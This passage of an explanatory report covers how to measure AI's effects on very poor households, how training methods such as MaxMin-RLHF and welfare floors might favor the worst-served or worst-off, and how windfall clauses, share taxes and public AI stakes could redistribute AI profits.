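A better study would begin by listing every household, including those without a phone, in several hundred villages and surveying what each one consumes. Researchers would then randomly choose which villages get access to an AI service, and survey everyone again after one year and after three, whether or not they had used it. They would report the results separately for people who had started below $3 a day and for the poorest tenth. Surveying everyone would capture gains that reach people indirectly,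 through a nurse or a forecast, as well as losses to laborers or rival traders nearby. A third group of villages should get the cost of the service in cash, since AI might help poor people but be worth less to them than the money.

The number of households such a study needs depends on how the service reaches people. Suppose one in 20 very poor households would use an AI tool directly, and consumption in those households would rise by 10 percent. The average gain across all very poor households would be 0.5 percent. If the standard deviation of consumption is half the average, researchers would need about 157,000 households in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that gain. If the service instead worked through a clinic or a forecast and half the households gained 10 percent, the average gain would be 5 percent and researchers would need about 1,600 households per group. Both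 numbers would be higher in practice because people in the same village tend to have good and bad years together.

Researchers can't run a randomized experiment on the loss of call-center jobs, but they could compare villages that send many workers to outsourcing cities with similar villages that send few, before and after AI takes over the work. They would have to survey families with nobody in the industry too, such as those who sold food to a household that lived on call-center wages.

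## Can an AI system be trained to protect the worst-off?

Developers can influence how an AI system treats the worst-off by choosing what to train it for. Someone has to decide that the system should favor the worst-off, and engineers then have to turn that decision into a score that training can raise. Researchers have tested ways of doing both, but most of the training methods protect people whose preferences the system serves badly, who may not be poor.

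### Who should choose the principle?

Gabriel suggested in 2020 that people could choose principles for AI without knowing their own place in society. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested this idea in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), which reports five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a game in which four players harvested trees from separate fields, some dense and some sparse. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would follow the principle of collecting as many trees as possible, which meant helping players with dense fields, or the principle of collecting trees for the most disadvantaged players. Some chose before learning which field they would have, and others chose afterwards. All expected a bonus that grew with their own harvest.

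People who didn't know their field were more likely to help the disadvantaged. In the second study, which had 890 participants, their odds of choosing the principle of helping them were 2.6 times as high as those of people who knew. That difference would raise a 50 percent share to 72 percent. The odds were 9.3 times as high in the first study, 2.2 times in the third and 4.5 times in the fourth. Gabriel and McKee (2023) report in *How can we build human values into AI?*, a summary for general readers, that almost three-quarters of people behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged.

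Gabriel and McKee also wrote that the pattern appeared in all five studies, but the fifth found no significant effect. In that study, participants saw bar charts of the results, with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of descriptions. So the wording may matter a great deal, since telling people that some players are "most disadvantaged" may itself encourage them to help.

After the game, the researchers assigned each person a new field and asked which principle they would choose next time. Some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged would now be worse off under that principle. In the second study, 66 percent of them kept it if they had first chosen without knowing their field, compared with 30 percent if they had known. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and would now be worse off under it, the figures were 29 percent and 33 percent. The next round was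 hypothetical, so people gave up nothing by keeping their principle.

Participants who chose without knowing their field mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice. One wrote, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone." In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness explained about 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk explained 6.5 percent and political views at most 2.5 percent. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil makes people think about fairness and doesn't merely make them cautious.

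There are two reasons to doubt this. Participants explained their choices after seeing the result, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons. Also, in the fourth study, the researchers told participants that the other players were computer programs. People behind the veil still favored the disadvantaged players, although there was nobody else to be fair to.

The studies are also narrow. All participants lived in the United Kingdom, the harvesting bonus was at most £1.50, and participants could choose between only two principles. Frohlich and colleagues offered a wider choice in 1987, and their groups preferred to maximize average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing similar mixed principles for AI. Until someone does, their results support giving the worst-off some priority, but don't show how much of the total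 harvest people would give up to help them.

### How training on human feedback works

Suppose developers have settled on a principle. They still need a way to train it into a language model, and the usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe three steps:

1. Developers train the language model on examples of good answers.
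2. People called raters compare pairs of answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts which one raters will prefer.
3. Developers adjust the language model so that its answers score well, with a penalty for moving too far from how it behaved after the first step.

The reward model turns scores into predictions with this formula, where r(A) is the score of answer A:

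Probability that a rater prefers A to B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 percent. If A scores one point more, it is 73 percent.

Pooling raters' comparisons causes a problem when the raters disagree. Suppose 80 percent of raters like long, cheerful film reviews, 20 percent like short ones, and everyone picks their favorite kind 90 percent of the time. The long review wins 74 percent of the pooled comparisons, so the reward model scores it about 1.05 points higher. This single score can't show that a fifth of the raters consistently prefer short reviews.

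The third step can then exaggerate the majority's lead. If the language model was equally likely to write either kind of review at first, and the penalty has a strength of 0.2, the best-scoring policy writes the long review 99.5 percent of the time, even though the minority supplied a fifth of the ratings.

Chakraborty and colleagues ran a similar experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Four-fifths of the training comparisons favored positive film reviews and one-fifth favored short ones. After ordinary RLHF, the model's reviews were very positive but did not reflect the preference for brevity. In a test with a larger model, they varied the sizes of two groups. With equal groups, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70 percent of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy fell to 42 percent, worse than chance.

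They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a group loses at least a certain amount when developers use one reward model for everyone. This minimum loss grows as the group's share of the ratings shrinks and as its preferences become more unusual.

### Raising the lowest group's reward

MaxMin-RLHF replaces the single reward with one for each group, and trains the language model to make the lowest of them as high as possible:

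maximize over π: [the smallest over groups u of E(r_u(x, y))] − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the language model's way of answering, x is a question and y is the model's answer. The term E(r_u(x, y)) is the average reward that group u's own reward model gives. KL measures how far π has moved from π_ref, the model before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The method works as follows:

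1. The algorithm starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices. It retrains each reward model on its own raters, then repeats the process until the groups settle. Developers choose the number of groups but don't need to know who belongs to which.
2. It calculates the average reward each group gets from the current language model.
3. It adjusts the language model to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest.
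4. It repeats the second and third steps many times.

Whether this helps depends on which answers are available. The table gives invented values, on a scale from 0 to 1, for three kinds of film review.

| Review | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and cheerful | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Short and gloomy | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Short and cheerful | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

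A model that maximizes the average writes long, cheerful reviews. One that maximizes the minimum writes short, cheerful reviews, which gains the minority 0.7 and lowers the average by only 0.1. If short, cheerful reviews were not an option, the second model could do no better than alternate between the other two kinds, which would give each group 0.5 and lower the average by 0.3.

A good compromise was possible in the GPT-2 experiment, and the model trained with MaxMin-RLHF reached it by writing reviews that were both positive and short. Chakraborty and colleagues then tried the method on Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. In one pair of groups, the majority preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 57.5 percent of the time, and the minority did so 60 percent of the time. After ordinary RLHF with a ten-to-one majority, the figures were 55 and 45 percent. MaxMin-RLHF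 therefore raised the minority's figure by 15 percentage points without lowering the majority's. But GPT-4 stood in for the raters and also judged the results, and real people may disagree less neatly.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with different group sizes and found that MaxMin-RLHF served the minority poorly when the minority supplied less than about 20 percent of the data. Each reward model learns only from its own group, so if a group supplies 2 percent of 10,000 comparisons, its model has only 200 examples. Training then focuses on raising a score that may not reflect what the group wants.

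The solution is to learn what groups have in common from everyone's data. Nearly all raters may value accuracy and clear writing, for example, so the reward model learns to recognize those traits from all 10,000 comparisons. The small group's 200 comparisons are then needed only to estimate how much weight its members give to each trait. This method raised win rates by up to 20 percent compared with MaxMin-RLHF. It should help least when a minority cares about something that no other group does.

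Another difficulty is that raters' choices can't show by themselves which group is worst served, even with more data. The formula for predicting choices uses only the difference between two scores. If we add 5 to every score in the majority's reward model, its predictions stay the same, but the minority may become the lowest group when it wasn't before. Developers therefore have to choose a zero point for each group, just as prioritarians have to define zero well-being. They could, for instance, count each group's gain over the original model's answers, but a group that the original model served terribly would then start level with everyone else.

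### Does aiming at the minimum raise it?

In two studies from the University of California, Irvine, language models predicted how groups of people would answer survey questions. Each group scored the predictions by how well they matched its members' views, and the studies compared several ways of combining these scores. Both used federated learning, in which each group keeps its own data and sends only scores to a central server.

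*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) treats each country in an international survey as a group. It compares the plain average and the minimum with an adaptive method, which gives more weight to groups with low past scores. A group's weight is proportional to e^((1−h)/0.1), where h is its past score. If one country has averaged 0.8 and another 0.7, their weights are 27 and 73 percent. The higher-scoring country still counts, whereas the minimum would ignore it. When all the scores are nearly equal, the method uses a plain average.

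The study's results favor the adaptive method less clearly than its conclusions do. In one test, the model ranked the possible answers to each question, and the researchers scored it by how many it put in the right place. The worst-served country scored 0.45 under the adaptive method, 0.44 under the minimum rule and 0.47 under the plain average. Training to please the best-served country also gave the worst-served one 0.45. These scores are so close that the choice of rule seems to have mattered little in that test.

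A follow-up study, *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), found a clearer advantage for an improved adaptive method, tested on three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. On the international survey, the method gave the worst-served country a higher score than the minimum rule did in all three models, and a higher average too. It improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28 percent compared with plain averaging. On a survey of American demographic groups, the minimum rule sometimes did better for the worst-served group. When the Llama model ranked answers, for instance, that group scored 0.294 under the minimum rule and 0.285 under the adaptive method.

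Aiming at the minimum doesn't always produce the highest minimum. One reason is that training with the minimum rule uses one group's score at a time and discards the rest. Another is that these studies combined the groups' scores separately for each question, but judged each group by its average over all questions. For example, one model might score 0.9 and 0.5 on two questions for country A, and 0.5 and 0.9 for country B. A second model might score 0.6 on both questions for both countries. The minimum rule ranks the second model higher because its lowest score on each question is 0.6 instead of 0.5. But both countries average 0.7 with the first model and only 0.6 with the second.

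MaxMin-RLHF compares groups by their average reward over all questions, so it should avoid this second problem. The federated studies are thus better evidence against using maximin carelessly than against maximin itself.

### Guarantees and floors

Ordinary RLHF pools everybody's preferences, but it is not reliably utilitarian, because comparisons record which answer people prefer and not how much they prefer it. Suppose six people in ten value answer X at 0.6 and answer Y at 0.5, while the other four value X at 0 and Y at 1. X wins the vote by six to four, although its average value is 0.36 and Y's is 0.70.

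The ratio of the best possible average to the average a method achieves is its distortion, which here is 0.70/0.36, or about 1.9. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, build on a proof by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang about how low a method can keep distortion in the worst case. If each person makes one comparison and values lie between 0 and 1, the limit is

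(s/2) × (e^s + 1) / (e^s − 1)

where s measures how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. The limit is 1.08 when s is 1, about 2.1 when s is 4 and about 5 when s is 10. Surprisingly, it is harder to serve people well when they choose more reliably. If people sometimes pick the answer they like less, they do so more often when they barely care, so the pattern of mistakes reveals how strongly they feel. If they never make mistakes, a mild preference looks the same as a desperate one.

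Nash learning from human feedback, a method for finding a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote, reaches this limit for the population as a whole. But a good average can hide a bad result for a small group, so Brodkey and colleagues designed a method that meets the same limit for every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. Their method can give different answers to different people, which avoids some of the conflicts that a single answer would create.

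They tested the new method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, grouped by characteristics such as age, gender and knowledge of coffee. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Serving coffees at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning, which trains on everyone's preferences together, served that group worse than random choice did.

The guarantee has two drawbacks for anyone concerned with the worst-off. First, it compares each group with the best that one fixed mix of answers could do for that group, so if the best available answer is worth only 0.2 to a group, the group counts as perfectly served when it gets 0.2. Second, developers must list the groups beforehand and know which ones each user belongs to.

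Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion about ordinary RLHF. Under their assumptions, it gives people the same average results as picking a random rater for each question and following that rater's choice. In the film example, this means writing the long review 74 percent of the time, as RLHF would with a penalty strength of 1. The minority gets its choice some of the time, but the method still ignores how much each choice matters to people.

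They propose to maximize average welfare while guaranteeing every person a floor:

maximize w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ, with Uᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every person i

Uᵢ is person i's welfare relative to what it would be under a model that chooses at random, wᵢ is that person's weight, and bᵢ is their floor. A floor of zero means nobody does worse than they would with random choices. The solution is the same as if the developers had maximized a weighted sum, with extra weight for anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor. Developers can also raise a common floor as high as possible, which gives maximin.

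A modest floor can lower the average less than maximin does. In the film example, the minority gets 0.5 if the model writes the short, cheerful review five times out of seven and the long one otherwise. The average is then 0.73, compared with 0.7 under maximin and 0.8 with no floor. Such a floor is close to the compromise that groups in Frohlich and colleagues' experiments chose for income.

Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the effects of such floors using 2,387 people's ratings of chatbot answers. Some people did worse than random under ordinary RLHF, and some did so even under the model with the highest average welfare. Floors protected them, but average welfare fell as the floors rose. Most of this drop came from a few people whose floors were hard to meet. That is a serious objection to floors if those people merely have odd tastes, but a much weaker one if the answers could harm them.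 People may also be tempted to exaggerate their dislikes, since anyone who seems close to falling below a floor gets extra weight.

Somebody has to set the floors and weights, which gives that person power over everyone else. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that developers who use ordinary RLHF already have this power, because they choose the raters.

### The worst-served and the worst-off

All these methods define a badly treated group as one whose preferences the model satisfies poorly, so a rich group can count as badly treated. Srewa and colleagues plotted results for eight American groups, including people who hadn't finished high school and people with incomes of at least $100,000. After adaptive training, men scored lowest. A method that helps the lowest-scoring group would therefore have helped men before people who hadn't finished high school.

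A subsistence farmer may be delighted with a chatbot's advice about maize and still live on $1,000 a year without access to a clinic. If she rates its answers 0.9 and a wealthy lawyer rates them 0.6, training to raise the lowest score improves the answers for the lawyer.

People who never use AI don't appear in the comparison. A group with no ratings has no reward model, so the "lowest group" is only the lowest among those who took part. In low-income countries, about one person in 600 was using ChatGPT in April 2025. A company could raise its lowest group's score every year without changing anything for people who don't use its system.

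AI also affects people when somebody else uses it, and the user's satisfaction may be a poor guide to those people's interests. A nurse may like a tool that saves her time even if her patients recover no faster. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested their method on people's opinions about who should receive kidneys and donated food. A floor in those tests protects the people who gave their opinions from decisions they dislike, but it doesn't ensure that any patient gets a kidney or any family gets a meal.

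Developers could instead name the poor as a group that deserves extra weight. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this might work when human feedback is too expensive to collect for every question. An AI model guesses most people's preferences, and developers pay for real answers where these would help most. The method uses the prioritarian formula, but replaces each person's well-being with how accurately the training data captures their preferences. It also lets developers give a chosen group extra weight. Ding and colleagues note that this group need not be the people whom the data represents worst.

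In one version, γ was 6 and members of the chosen group counted double. With real answers for only 20 percent of comparisons, the trained model closed 75 to 86 percent of the accuracy gap between using AI guesses alone and using real answers alone. The people in this test were artificial profiles, and the researchers picked the favored group at random. The same method could favor people living on less than $3 a day, but developers would have to find them first. If one user in 1,000 is that poor, a random sample would need about a million users to include 1,000 of them. Guessing people's incomes from their phones or locations would be cheaper, but would misclassify some of the poorest.

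Even then, the model would only learn which answers poor people prefer. The assistant in the harvesting game was more useful because it gave trees to the players who had the fewest. Developers could train a real system to do something similar if they could measure what each person or place has. For example, an AI system that sends medicines to clinics could learn from delivery and stock records, with a reward based on the clinics that have the least, so patients would benefit without having to rate anything.

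Maximin would be a risky reward for such a system. If floods cut off one clinic, its stock stays at zero whatever the system does, so every plan for the other clinics gets the same score. Leximin would break such ties. Counting the total shortfall below a minimum stock would also work, and would let the system weigh a very expensive delivery to one remote clinic against cheaper deliveries to several others.

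## How would a windfall clause collect the money?

Somebody has to pay for the medicines that an AI system sends to the emptiest clinics. If AI makes a few companies enormously rich, they could provide some of the money. A windfall clause would have them commit to this before they know whether they will be rich. EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* traces the idea to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and O'Keefe and colleagues developed it in a full report in 2020.

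### What would a company promise?

The clause is a contract between an AI company and a distributor, an organization that would receive the money and spend it for humanity's benefit. The company owes nothing unless its profits are large compared with gross world product, the total yearly output of the world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues call profits a windfall if they reach about 1 percent of gross world product in a year, which they thought unlikely but possible.

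Signing early is much cheaper than signing when a windfall is close. In one of the proposal's examples, a company in 2019 has a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward, and would then owe $488 billion a year. After discounting, the proposal puts the cost of the promise at $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The proposal's formula discounts a little too heavily, and an ordinary 10 percent discount rate gives about $1.1 billion. But if the company had a 10 percent chance of owing the same annual amount starting five years after signing, the promise would cost it about $330 billion.

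O'Keefe and colleagues expect that signing a windfall clause would help a company recruit researchers and win customers, and they think it would make governments less likely to seize the company's assets or tax it heavily. Fear of seizure has led a company to offer money before. The mining company Union Minière made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo, and in 1946 it offered the colonial government a large check for social welfare. The governor refused it because he didn't want people to notice how big the profits were.

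These benefits would start at signing, long before any large payments. Even so, no major AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause.

### How much would it owe?

The windfall function is the schedule that states how much a signatory owes at each level of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues want it to meet six criteria:

1. Outsiders can easily check what the company owes.
2. The amount depends on the size of the world economy, so that ordinary growth doesn't turn ordinary profits into a windfall.
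3. The payments are large enough to make a real difference to the problems AI causes.
4. The company pays small sums before it reaches a windfall, which makes it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound.
5. The company always keeps more if it earns more.
6. The company can still compete with rivals that haven't signed.

Their illustrative function works like income tax brackets and applies to profits before tax.

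| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share owed of the profits in that bracket |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company with profits equal to 2 percent of world output owes nothing on the first 0.1 percent. It owes 1 percent of the next 0.9 percent, which is 0.009 percent of world output, and 20 percent of the remaining 1 percent, which is 0.2 percent. The total is 0.209 percent of world output, or about a tenth of the company's profits.

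The next table converts this into dollars, using the International Monetary Fund's estimate of about $117 trillion for world output in 2025.

| Profits as a share of world output | Profits | Amount owed | Share of profits owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $117 billion | $0 | 0% |
| 0.5% | $585 billion | $4.7 billion | 0.8% |
| 1% | $1.17 trillion | $10.5 billion | 0.9% |
| 2% | $2.34 trillion | $245 billion | 10.5% |
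| 10% | $11.7 trillion | $2.1 trillion | 18.1% |
| 20% | $23.4 trillion | $8 trillion | 34% |

The function meets the fifth criterion much better than the third. A company always keeps at least half of each extra dollar. But a company that earned more than a trillion dollars a year could owe only about $10 billion, or $13 for each person in extreme poverty.

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco had profits that reached the second bracket. Apple was the most profitable technology company, with profits of about 0.06 percent of world output. Since then, at least four technology companies have passed 0.1 percent, according to their annual reports.

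| Company | Financial year ending | Profit before tax | Share of world output | Would owe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | December 2025 | $159 billion | 0.14% | $420 million |
| Nvidia | January 2026 | $141 billion | 0.12% | $240 million |
| Apple | September 2025 | $133 billion | 0.11% | $160 million |
| Microsoft | June 2025 | $124 billion | 0.11% | $70 million |

Together they would owe about $890 million, or 11 cents for each person on Earth. Each would have to be seven to ten times as profitable to reach the 20 percent bracket.

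Most of these profits don't come from selling AI models. As the magazine Prospect points out, Apple sells phones and Microsoft sells software, and the developers of leading models have struggled to make any profit. Anthropic announced a profit for the second quarter of 2026, but many observers doubted the accounting. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had taken in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. A clause based on profits would collect nothing from a company that was losing money, even if investors valued it at a trillion dollars.

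### Could a company avoid paying?

In a 2020 critique, later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI researcher Jan Leike argued that a company making $11 trillion a year might rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for that year. That figure assumes a much stricter clause than the illustrative one, under which the company would owe about $2 trillion in today's world economy. Avoiding a $2 trillion payment would still be reason to spend heavily on lawyers.

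The most familiar way to avoid paying is to move profits into another company. Large firms often reduce their taxes this way, by reporting profits in subsidiaries abroad. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries. A contract can cover profits worldwide, whereas a tax authority usually has to share its claim with other countries. The company also couldn't lawfully empty its accounts by paying dividends first, because it would have to set aside what it owed.

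Reinvestment is harder to deal with. Suppose a company would make a profit of $2.34 trillion, but spends half of it on research and on training new models. Its profit falls to $1.17 trillion, and what it owes falls from $245 billion to $10.5 billion. The company hasn't cheated if the spending is genuine, and it may owe more later if the research succeeds. But it could keep doing this for decades, and people who are poor now can't wait that long.

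O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing payments on the company's stock market value instead, since managers can't lower it without angering shareholders. But a company might then owe payments in a year when it made no money.

A company could also sell its technology to a buyer that hasn't signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit, so the company would still owe its share. That works if the buyer pays the full value in cash. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by John Bridge, describes a sale that would avoid the clause. A large shareholder privately believes that one division has an 80 percent chance of producing a windfall, and nobody else has noticed. The shareholder makes the company sell the division cheaply to an outside firm in exchange for that firm's shares, which the company then gives to its own shareholders. The shareholders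 still own part of the windfall, but the clause doesn't apply to it.

### What could a court do?

The distributor could sue, but Bridge doubts it would get much. Bridge was a law student and considered only English law, although other countries with similar legal systems have broadly similar rules. English courts usually award damages, which are money to make up for a loss. For a missed chance of future income, the judge estimates how likely that income was and awards nothing if the chance was "remote speculation".

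A company can have a financial reason to break its windfall promise early, which lawyers call efficient breach. If its engineers think there is an even chance that it will owe $245 billion in a given year, the promise costs it an average of about $122 billion for that year. But if a skeptical judge puts the chance at 1 percent, breaking the promise costs about $2.5 billion in damages, plus legal fees.

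A court can instead order a company to do what it promised, which lawyers call specific performance. But English courts won't do this for a promise that was purely a gift, or if they think damages would be enough. They also won't make a company break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith, so a sale could put the technology permanently out of reach.

Bridge suggests several repairs. The distributor could promise something in return, so that the clause isn't just a gift. A panel of experts, instead of a judge, could estimate the chance of a windfall, though the company would try to appoint skeptics. The two sides could also agree in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation, but Bridge thinks a court would probably strike this out as an unfair penalty. The most promising repair is for the company to owe shares instead of cash. English courts treat some shares as unique,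 and are more willing to order a company to hand over something the distributor couldn't buy elsewhere.

American law may be more favorable. O'Keefe and colleagues note that American courts have traditionally enforced promises to charities, sometimes even when the charity gave nothing in return. They worry more that a company with a windfall, which would be among the most powerful organizations in the world, could bribe or threaten the people enforcing the contract. They propose making the company pay the distributor's legal costs and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court, but they concede that no contract can guarantee the rule of law.

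Shareholders might also sue, on the grounds that directors had no right to give away their money. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts usually defer to directors' business decisions but expect donations to be reasonable. To judge what is reasonable, they have looked to the tax code, which lets companies deduct donations of up to 10 percent of taxable income. A company with profits of 2 percent of world output would owe slightly more than that limit.

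O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it. They compare the promise to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at about $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax, but that doesn't show the grant was unreasonable in 2005. This is a good defense of signing when a windfall is very unlikely. It weakens as AI companies grow, because a promise with an expected cost of $330 billion would be hard to justify as a way of attracting staff.

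### Would a clause make the race to build AI safer?

Investors may prefer companies that haven't signed a windfall clause, since those companies could keep all of a windfall. The companies most willing to share would then find it harder to raise money and might lose the race to build transformative AI. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the distributor ordinary shares and new investors preferred shares, which have a prior claim on profits. This would protect the new investors but leave less for the distributor.

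Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, argue that a clause could make the race safer if every competitor signed. They start from an earlier model in which companies race to build transformative AI. Each company has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so the one with the highest c − s wins. The winner's s is the chance that the world avoids a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. The expected payoffs are

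Winner: s

Loser: (1 − e) × s

Here s is the winner's safety in both lines, and e is "enmity", which measures how bad it is to lose. Losing is as bad as a disaster when e is 1 and as good as winning when e is 0.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than its rival's, and that e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, the rival can win only by choosing a safety below 0.2. Winning that way would be worth just under 0.2 to the rival, while losing to the leader is worth 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, so the rival has no reason to go that low. If the leader were any safer, the rival would do better by undercutting it. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. In general, the winner's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

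A windfall clause makes losing less bad. Suppose the winner gives away a share τ of its prize, and companies value money given away at 1 − d times money the winner keeps. The race then works as if enmity were

e′ = e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ × d)

If the winner gives away half of its prize and d is 0.2, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28. The leader's safety rises to 0.72, so the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 28 percent. Even so, both companies gain, as the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 and the rival's from 0.20 to 0.47. Giving away 65 percent would make the race completely safe.

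Bova and colleagues find that companies have more to gain from a clause when the race is more dangerous, for example because there are more competitors. In their version, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company has to worry about signing alone. They also find that companies that sign early would rarely want to leave once they learned who was ahead. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it can already be fully safe without giving up its lead, because it would lose money by staying in and gain nothing.

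The model depends on companies placing a high value on money they give away. In the main example, two companies don't yet know who will lead, and the chance of disaster is about 23 percent without a clause. Pledging the whole prize reduces that chance to zero, but the companies are better off only if they value a donated dollar at about 60 cents or more (d of at most about 0.4). Some founders might value donations that highly, but most shareholders probably wouldn't.

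The pledges in the model are also much larger than those in O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative function, under which a company with profits equal to 2 percent of world output gives away about a tenth of them. Putting τ = 0.1 into the earlier example reduces the chance of disaster only from 60 to 56 percent. So the clause that companies would be most willing to sign would do little to slow a race, and one competitor that refused to sign could eliminate even that small effect.

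### Could the public own shares instead?

Several newer plans involve shares instead of future profits. Shares can change hands before a company makes any money, and their owner gains if the company's value rises. The table includes a windfall clause for comparison.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Legal force | When money arrives | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Profits above 0.1% of world output | Contract | After the company makes the profits | No major AI company appears to have signed |
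| Sanders's share tax | More than $200 million a year in AI sales | Tax law, if Congress passes it | As companies pay dividends | Bill introduced in June 2026 |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | An agreement with the government | Depends on the agreement | As the fund earns returns | Early talks reported in July 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | None, since it already owns the shares | Ownership | When it sells shares or receives dividends | About 26% in October 2025 |
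| Anthropic founders' pledges | Each founder's decision to give | Personal promise | As founders give | Reported in October 2026 |

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time tax that gives the public half of each large AI company. The company would pay in newly issued shares rather than cash. If it had 100 shares, it would issue another 100 to a public fund, and someone who had owned 10 percent would now own 5 percent. Newsday reports that companies whose sales later passed a set threshold would also owe the tax, and that Sanders expects the fund to be worth around $7 trillion.

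According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the fund could spend 5 percent of its average value each year, and Sanders estimated that the first payments would be about $1,000 per person. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American. But the fund couldn't sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in total dividends, which is more than the combined pre-tax profits of Alphabet, Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft. Sanders has acknowledged that many AI companies aren't yet profitable.

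The share tax is likely to face a legal challenge. O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that if the US government took shares in AI companies, courts might require it to compensate the owners. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who devised the tax, cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The case supports taxes paid in goods, but a court could still decide that taking half of a company is very different from taking some of its oyster shells.

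Fortune (2026) reports that about seven in ten Americans surveyed in June supported transferring half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. Roll Call nevertheless judged Sanders's bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, he will have to reintroduce it.

OpenAI prefers a voluntary version. Earlier in 2026 it proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. In July, talks about giving the Trump administration a 5 percent stake in OpenAI were at an early stage, according to the Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Prospect reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants Anthropic, Meta and Google to contribute the same share. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, its 5 percent would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 for each American.

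Bearer-Friend and Polcz object that companies and the president would negotiate such a deal in private, that the shares might carry no votes, and that a later administration could undo it. They also suspect that the companies would expect lighter regulation in return. Prospect notes that a government that owns AI shares loses money if it regulates AI companies strictly, which is also a problem for Sanders's plan. Norway, which has a large fund built on oil revenue, still issues licenses for new oil and gas projects in the Arctic. Sanders wants the fund to use its votes to block harmful decisions, but its managers would have to be willing to reduce the public's dividends.

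OpenAI once had something close to a windfall clause. From 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above the caps going to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, a stake of about 26 percent, then worth around $130 billion. The foundation will get more if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. It now has a valuable stake, but it gave up its claim to nearly all the returns in the most extreme outcomes.

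Any fixed stake involves a similar trade-off. Ignoring taxes, a 5 percent stake entitles its owner to more than the illustrative windfall function would collect until profits reach about 1.3 percent of world output. For a 26 percent stake, that threshold is about 13 percent, and a 50 percent stake always entitles its owner to more. A windfall clause is therefore a poor substitute for shares in any future that resembles the present, but it is better than a small stake if one company comes to dominate the world economy.

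Founders can also give away their own shares. Fortune reported in October 2026 that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and could do so without losing control of the company. At that rate, a founder with 1 percent of a company worth $1 trillion would give $8 billion. Such pledges need no act of Congress or shareholder vote, but they don't cover other shareholders' equity. They may also be hard to enforce. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to donate most of their wealth, is not legally binding.

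### How much would a government need to collect?

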